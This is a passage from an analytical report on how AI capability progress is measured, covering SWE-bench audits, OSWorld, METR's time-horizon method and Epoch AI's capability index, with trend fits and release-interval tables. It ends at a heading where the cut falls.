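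The audit affects the end of the trend most. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were far below the ceiling, so faulty tests cannot have caused the large rise from 2024 to mid-2025. Memorised fixes may have contributed, but the audit does not estimate how many points they added. The scores are still good evidence of a large improvement in software repair, though not of its exact size or pace.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited the new one and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs 484 of the older benchmark's problems and substantially upgraded the scaffold it uses in February 2026, so a model's score there may also depend on when Epoch AI ran the test.

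### Computer use and customer service

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use ordinary software, for example to edit a spreadsheet or change a setting, and checks the result automatically. When researchers introduced the test in April 2024, the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. Anthropic reported 14.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, and 22.0% when it allowed the model more steps. OpenAI reached 38.1% in January 2025 with the model behind Operator, its browser agent. Anthropic then reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

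Agents went from about a sixth of the human score on OSWorld to about nine tenths of it in 19 months. The size of the gain is uncertain because Anthropic's two later scores come from a revised version of the benchmark with many corrected tasks. Scores also depend heavily on test conditions, since allowing Claude 3.5 Sonnet extra steps raised its score by half.

Progress on one kind of agent task may not carry over to a similar one. In τ2-bench, a model acts as a customer-service agent and uses tools to solve a customer's problem. OpenAI emphasised GPT-5's score of 96.7% on the telecom tasks, compared with 58.2% for o3. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than o3 on the retail tasks (81.1% against 80.2%) and slightly lower on the airline tasks (62.6% against 64.8%).

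### How METR measures a time horizon

METR arranges tasks by how long they take people, because the percentage of tasks an agent completes says little about their length. Kwa and colleagues describe its original suite of 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest were 66 single-step questions that took a person up to 30 seconds, such as which of four files is a shell script. The longest took eight hours or more, such as making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

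METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed them on the same tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people took one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. This excludes many attempts at the longer tasks, where people succeeded in 286 of 558. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

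Each agent then attempts every task about eight times. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. A program finds the values of h and β that fit the agent's successes and failures best. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks each count for less, so that a single kind of task does not dominate the result.

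The same curve gives the 80% time horizon. A success rate of 80% means four successes for every failure, so β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between 1 and about 0.77. With a fivefold gap, a 50% horizon of 214 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 43 minutes and a 95% horizon of 7 minutes. The 95% figure is illustrative, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, which doubled every 207.

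A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on every task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

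### From four minutes to five hours

METR (2026) replaced the 2025 suite in January with one of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly because some were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR retested only some of the models. The table gives the retested models' 50% time horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

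| Model | Release | 2025 suite | 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 5 (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
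| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 122 (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. These intervals are so wide that the order of neighbouring models is often uncertain. On the 2026 suite, for instance, GPT-5's interval overlaps most of Claude Opus 4.5's. The growth rate is more certain than any single value, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all models together.

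METR finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The result depends heavily on the earliest release date included in the fit.

| Models included | 2025 suite | 2026 suite | Growth per year, 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
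| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2026 result for the full period uses older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. Kwa and colleagues' original figure for 2019 to early 2025 was 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240.

Doubling times get shorter as the starting date moves later, which suggests that growth sped up. Epoch AI's estimate of a 40% acceleration in October 2024 also suggests this. On the 2026 suite, the horizon barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then grew about 12-fold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore begins at the end of a slow period, and it covers few models. It describes 2024 and 2025 well but is a risky basis for a longer trend.

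Kwa and colleagues found even faster growth on SWE-bench Verified. Using reviewers' estimates of how long each fix would take, they calculated that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They attribute at least part of the difference to the estimates, which were for people already familiar with the code and were especially low for the easiest problems. Low estimates make the early models' horizons too short, so later growth looks faster. Memorisation could also make growth look faster if later models had seen more of the solutions.

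### Which GPT jump was larger

GPT-4 made a larger jump than GPT-5 in Epoch AI's comparison, which used results from the 2025 suite. With results from the other suite, GPT-5's jump is larger.

On the 2026 suite, GPT-5's 214 minutes is 61 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. That is 5.9 doublings (log₂ 61) in 29 months, or one every 4.9 months. METR has no new result for GPT-3, but GPT-4's 3.5 minutes is roughly 23 times its old GPT-3 estimate of nine seconds.

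| Jump | 2025 suite | 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold, doubling every 6.5 months | 23-fold, doubling every 7.4 months (old estimate for GPT-3) |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold, doubling every 6.2 months | 61-fold, doubling every 4.9 months |

METR ran the original GPT-4, unchanged, on the new tasks with its old testing software, so the 35% drop in that model's horizon must come from the tasks and from chance. METR considers the new suite better overall but thinks the mix of difficulty is slightly different.

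The 61-fold figure is very uncertain. Dividing the low end of GPT-5's interval by the high end of GPT-4's gives a 17-fold increase, while dividing the high end of GPT-5's by the low end of GPT-4's gives 300-fold. The true range is probably narrower because the two models' errors are related, but a 25-fold increase is still plausible.

Equal multiples of task length also may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which more accurately predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from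 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This matters for GPT-5 because about half of its 5.9 doublings over GPT-4 fall in the flat stretch. A rough calculation that leaves out that stretch gives GPT-4 a gain of 3.7 doublings over GPT-3 (from nine seconds to two minutes) and GPT-5 a gain of 2.8 over GPT-4 (from 30 minutes to 214), which again makes GPT-4's jump the larger one. This calculation goes beyond Nguyen and Fithian's own analysis and treats a nearly flat stretch as completely flat, but it shows that METR's data are not enough to determine which jump was larger. Both were very large, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons grew exponentially.

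### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

For most of 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, but according to *How to game the METR plot*, that year's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the study's authors said the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. A few tasks can therefore shift a leading model's result considerably.

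The topics of those 14 tasks were public, so a developer could train for them, even by accident. METR (2026) tested for this by excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are fully public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, so leaked tasks are unlikely to explain the trend. The main exception was a model from 2026.

Adding longer tasks did not fully solve the problem, because METR had valid human times for only 5 of the 31 longest and used estimates for the rest. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, and 80% of single human attempts within a factor of three. With errors this large, many of the tasks that appear longest probably have times that are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's attempt to correct for this made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude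 Opus 4.5. For the strongest model METR had measured as of March 2026, the estimated reduction was about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

METR also found a mistake in its calculation. The program had been maximising the fit minus a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most tasks, so there are few failures on long tasks to show where its curve should fall. A shallower curve then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the mistake had slightly exaggerated growth. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's stayed the same, the jump between them would be 49-fold instead of 61-fold, with a doubling every 5.2 months.

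Because of the curve's shape, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take people only seconds, and the program makes the whole curve shallower to account for this. When METR changed the results of one 2026 model so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by as much as 100%. Most of the resulting estimates remain within METR's published intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

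By February, METR (2026) considered even the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. All the 2025 estimates are well below that limit, though the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval on the 2025 suite exceeds it.

### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar code

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score them. Ordinary work often involves other people, changing circumstances and goals that are hard to check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. However, performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, and showed no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This supports using the suite to measure the pace of progress, although even its messier tasks are tidier than many real projects.

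Human time can also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, yet struggles with simple spatial problems. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length.

METR uses times from people who were new to each task. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. If the same ratio applied to GPT-5, its 214-minute horizon would correspond to about 12 to 43 minutes of work for someone who already knew the code.

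## Composite indexes and fitted trend lines

To extend its measurements, METR must write longer tasks and time people on them, and its tasks rarely go beyond software. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, takes far less work to maintain because it mostly combines scores that developers and testers have already produced. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks, in subjects including common sense, mathematics, video, web research and programming. Epoch AI also uses the index as its main evidence that progress sped up in 2024.

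### How the index joins separate tests

Hardly any two models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the first version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code.

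The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α(C − D) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
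| Expected score | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The formula accounts for saturation, so a ten-point gain in capability adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the scale but only 10 near the top.

Solving the formula for C gives C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α, so the gap between model and benchmark is the log-odds of the score divided by the slope. This lets us compare models that share no test. Suppose an older benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and the same slope of 0.2. Model A scores 50% on it, which puts A at 120. Model B scores 88% on the older benchmark and 12% on the newer one, and both results put B at 130. Model C scores 50% on the newer benchmark, which puts C at 140. A and C have no test in common, but B's results link the two benchmarks and put C 20 points ahead of A.

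Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to find the values that best reproduce all the scores. Because the program does not use release dates or training computation, the method does not build in any trend over time.

The benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero is arbitrary on this scale, so only differences between capabilities are meaningful, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

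Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 2 ln 4/α points of capability, where α is the slope, which is 13 points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 more sharply but saturates much sooner.

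The current version of the index uses Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. The two anchor models have no range because every other model's range is relative to them.

### What one point is worth

According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the index roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that rule, the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 come to about 4.8 doublings, or a 27-fold increase. On METR's 2025 suite, the increase was 25-fold.

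The rule comes from much the same models, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. But METR's tasks were not in the original index, and Ho and colleagues still found that estimated capability was closely related to the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median R² was 0.62.

### Scores by family

These scores all come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The last column shows each model's gain over the same developer's previous model in the table.

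| Model | Version released | ECI | 90% interval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 13.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 2.9 |
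| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 | 3.3 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 | 113.4–123.8 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 140.9–144.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | 7.0 |
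| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 116.9 | 110.6–119.7 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | 122.6–129.4 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 135.6 | 132.1–137.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 8.4 |

More than half of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1. The gain from o3 to GPT-5 was about a fifth as large, despite GPT-5's new major version number. Anthropic also made its largest gain with its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although its October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 134.3.

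Google's four gains are nearly equal in size, but the time between models ranges from under two months to about nine, so the pace of improvement varied several-fold.

Claude Opus 4 scored only 1.2 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their intervals overlap heavily. METR's time horizons show a much clearer difference. This is probably because Anthropic had concentrated on long coding tasks, which are a small part of the index. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared actual scores with those the formula predicts. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

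The developers' scores also converged. Claude 2 was nearly 7 points behind GPT-4 when it was released, and Gemini 1.0 Pro was 9 behind. At the end of 2025, the three companies' models in the table were within 3.3 points of each other. A developer that starts behind can gain faster than the frontier moves, so Google's gain of 36 points in 23 months is a poor measure of the overall pace. It also overstates Google's own progress, because Gemini 1.0 Pro was a mid-size model and the data have no score for the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Trend analyses avoid the catch-up problem by using only models that set a record when they were released.

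### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI fitted a bent line to these records using data up to December 2025. The data covered 149 models released since December 2021, 17 of which set a record. A program tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, fitting two straight segments that met at each date, and chose the date with the smallest squared error.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
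| Pace after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. Epoch AI used two standard measures. For n points, k fitted quantities and a total squared error RSS,

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k and BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

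and lower is better. Epoch AI counted two quantities for the straight line and four for the bent one. The bent line did better on both measures, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. By the AIC formula, it left about 42% less squared error. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, the bent line won 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

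This is reasonable evidence of a speed-up, but weaker than it looks. The penalty treats the date of the bend as one ordinary quantity, but trying 5,000 dates gives the bent line many chances to fit noise. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial data with a constant pace, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In their real data, they also found a break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under the twofold threshold they had set. Since both analyses use much the same benchmark scores, the second result adds little independent support.

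The four records from before 2023 are particularly uncertain. The interval for DeepMind's Gopher, the first of them, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says its conclusions do not change substantially without the older data.

The estimated date of the break needs even more caution. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, five months after that date and just outside the estimate's interval. One explanation is that the fitted line has two segments that must meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump. If the record jumped in the autumn, the line has to start climbing earlier.

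A dating problem may also have contributed. The December 2025 data list a single Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a record score of 132.3. The September 2026 data list two versions, one from May 2024 that scored 127.2 and one from September 2024 that scored 132.7. The earlier analysis therefore seems to have dated a September score to May, which would shift the estimated break earlier.

### Eight curves on four metrics

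Epoch AI initially compared the bent line only with a straight one. In April 2026, its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* added gradually bending curves to the comparison. In the formulas below, y is the measured capability, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted quantities.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, then a new constant pace |
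| Bent line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A pace that keeps rising, in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that grows by the same percentage each year |
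| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | A score that becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later models:

1. It fitted the curve to the early data only, which for the ECI meant models up to June 2024.
2. It measured how far the predictions missed the actual scores over the next six months.
3. It added one more observation and repeated the process to the end of the data.

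It did this for four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the 2026 suite, a metric combining results on individual mathematics questions, and another doing the same for the second version of WeirdML.

Three of the four measures, all but WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration. For those three, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, including one meant to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

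Predicting unseen scores is a harder test than fitting known ones, so this report is stronger evidence of acceleration than the bent line alone. But the researchers who thought of separating reasoning models from other models already knew how the record had developed. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released.

The three accelerating metrics also overlap. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and the mock AIME, which are all part of the ECI too. METR's tasks are a more independent check, but they are mostly programming.

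A single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused reinforcement learning on such conditions, so progress there may have continued at its old pace. But the data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change reliably. The WeirdML result is therefore a reason to doubt that the acceleration was general, but it does not prove that the acceleration was limited to certain subjects.

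### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the ECI records of reasoning models and other models, which gave rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The fits use thirteen reasoning models, some from 2026, and ten others. With only the nine reasoning models released by December 2025, the slope is still about 13 points a year.

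On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line at about 132.6, a jump of nearly 5 points, or around nine months of progress at the older pace.

The lower figure depends heavily on GPT-4, which was about 3 points above the line for models without reasoning in March 2023. The next record in the data, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points higher. Refitting the line to Epoch AI's scores without GPT-4 gives almost 11 points a year instead of 6. The jump in September 2024 remains about 5 points.

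A description of the whole period should include GPT-4, because the slow year after its release really happened. But the result without it affects the explanation for the change in pace. Models without reasoning were already improving quickly from early 2024, before OpenAI released o1. In these data, reasoning models clearly brought a jump, but much of the change in pace may have started earlier.

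Epoch AI's classification adds to the uncertainty because, for simplicity, it treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. This does not affect the upper line, which counts only record-setting models, but it ends the lower line in February 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was released that July, four months before the company's separate "Thinking" version. It scored 140.6, nearly 3 points above where the lower line would have been by then. Some later non-reasoning models may have learned from the output of reasoning models, so their scores do not show how models would have progressed without reasoning models.

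In its April report, Epoch AI acknowledges that the division is not clean, because over the same few months developers also used more reinforcement learning and let models do more computation for each answer.

### Why different curves fit the same records

A quadratic fitted to the bent line from December 2021 to December 2025 stays within about 1.5 points of it. GPT-4's interval is 9 points wide and o1's is 3, so a few records are not enough to tell reliably which curve is right. If both curves are extended past December 2025, they are about 4 points apart after one year and 10 after two.

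The choice of curve affects the interpretation of past progress as well as forecasts. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the index rose by 20 points, or almost 18 a year. If a bent line is right, this rise mainly reflects a lasting change of pace, with some luck in the choice of dates. If two separate lines are right, about 5 of the 20 points came from a one-time switch to reasoning models, and the underlying pace was closer to 13 points a year.

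A smooth curve would mean that the pace was still rising at the end of 2025 and that 2024 was not a turning point. One might expect this if AI tools were steadily speeding up AI research, although other causes could produce the same shape. A hyperbola would reach an infinite score on a definite date. A good fit to past data does not make that plausible, since a curve can match the data closely without describing what drives it.

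### How far the scores can shift

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. In its December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, the scores were 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. Over the same period, GPT-4's interval shrank from 18 points to 9, but the size of the jump to GPT-5 still depends on which version of GPT-4 is used. The jump is 24 points from the March 2023 original and 28 from the June 2023 update, which scores 121.9, about 4 points lower than the original.

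Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only favourable results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running several benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Developers can also train for particular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with benchmarks that none had. Models appeared more capable on the reported ones, by about two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so this difference is not statistically significant.

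The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the more basic objection that the logistic formula creates the equal intervals on which any claim of acceleration depends. Under that formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on a test counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, but the benchmark scores do not establish that the two gains are equal. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted equally well.

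The post treats the exact formula as a minor problem for the broad picture and the choice of benchmarks as a larger one. Designers choose benchmarks that distinguish between the models available at the time. If newer tests have a different spread of difficulty, a change in the tests could look like a change in the models. This could well distort the speed-up estimated from both the ECI and METR's results. It cannot explain the whole speed-up, however, because o1 also scored far higher than GPT-4o on MATH Level 5, whose questions date from 2021.

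The choice of subjects probably matters more. By a rough count, mathematics and programming make up about a third of the original benchmarks but 10 of the 22 published since 2024, which do most to separate recent models. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, the estimated average pace barely changed, but this doesn't test the choice of subjects, because random selections keep roughly the same mix. The method also treats each benchmark as separate evidence, so two similar tests count twice.

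Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check automatically. The original list also has no test of spoken conversation, so the long lack of progress in ChatGPT's voice mode does not lower OpenAI's scores.

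## Shorter intervals between releases

Epoch AI also uses its index to track which model had the highest score on each day since GPT-4's release. By its count, GPT-4 led for 352 days, o1 for 98 and GPT-5 for 61. The 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks, roughly a seventh of GPT-4's time in the lead. Developers can release models more often without improving them any faster, so capability did not necessarily grow seven times faster.

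### Days between one developer's flagships

Intervals between releases from the same company shortened much less. The table uses the release dates given earlier for each family, and Epoch AI's date for Claude 3.

| Developer | Time from each family to the next |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, 237 days; to GPT-4o, 189; to o1, 122; to o3, 216; to GPT-5, 113; to GPT-5.2, 126 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3, 233 days; to Claude 3.5, 112; to Claude 3.7, 249; to Claude 4, 87; to Claude 4.5, 130 |
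| Google | Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 1.5, about 2 months; to Gemini 2.0, 10; to Gemini 2.5, 3; to Gemini 3, 8 |

OpenAI's first three intervals between releases averaged 183 days, and its last three averaged 152. Anthropic's last two intervals were short, but they followed its longest one. Google's intervals show no trend.

The result depends on which models count as flagships. If GPT-5.1 counts, the 126 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 become two intervals of 98 and 28 days. If the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts, Anthropic's longest interval becomes two intervals of 124 and 125 days.

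### Time at the top of the index

Epoch AI's September 2026 data also include the size of each step. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the table uses 25 March 2025, the date implied by o1's 98-day lead, instead of the 31 March date in the September data.

| Model | Took the lead | ECI | Gain over previous leader | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | – | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
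| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 22 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 55 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.4 | 58 |
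| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 56 |

Leads that began in 2024 lasted 65 days on average, and those that began in 2025 lasted 45. Most of the shortening therefore came at once, when GPT-4's long lead ended.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two possible explanations for these figures, that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match and that competition has since become much fiercer. Both are plausible, but competition explains only some of the changes in the lead. OpenAI's models led for 834 of the 1,003 days from GPT-4's release to GPT-5.2 Pro's, and in five of the 13 changes OpenAI overtook one of its own models.

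Several changes of leader are also too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90% intervals of the two scores are about 7 and 9 points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

If a new leader had to beat the old one by at least 2 points, GPT-4 would have led for 426 days, until GPT-4o. The later leads that ended by December 2025 would have a median of 108 days instead of about seven weeks. With a 3-point margin, the median would be 96 days. With either margin, leads still became much shorter after GPT-4, by a factor of roughly four or five.

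Refitting the index can also change the list. Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points short of the lead in Epoch AI's June 2026 data but led by 0.8 points in the September data.

### More releases, smaller steps

If the best score rises steadily by 12 points a year, models released six months apart will differ by 6 points, and models released three months apart will differ by 3.

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the best score rose by 28.9 points in 13 steps, or about 2.2 points per step. Apart from the two models that fix the scale, o1 has the narrowest 90% interval in the list, at 2.8 points wide, so a typical step is too small to show by itself whether progress is fast or slow. Two of the steps, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1, account for 12.7 of the 28.9 points, and the other 11 average 1.5.

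Release counts and gains can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's data list ten OpenAI models dated 2024 and 17 dated 2025, but the best score rose by 16.5 points in 2024, in six steps, and by only 12.4 in 2025, in seven. The split between the two years depends heavily on o1's release date, so progress did not necessarily slow down. If o1 had come out three weeks later, the gains would have been 10.5 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025.

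### Counting days instead of releases

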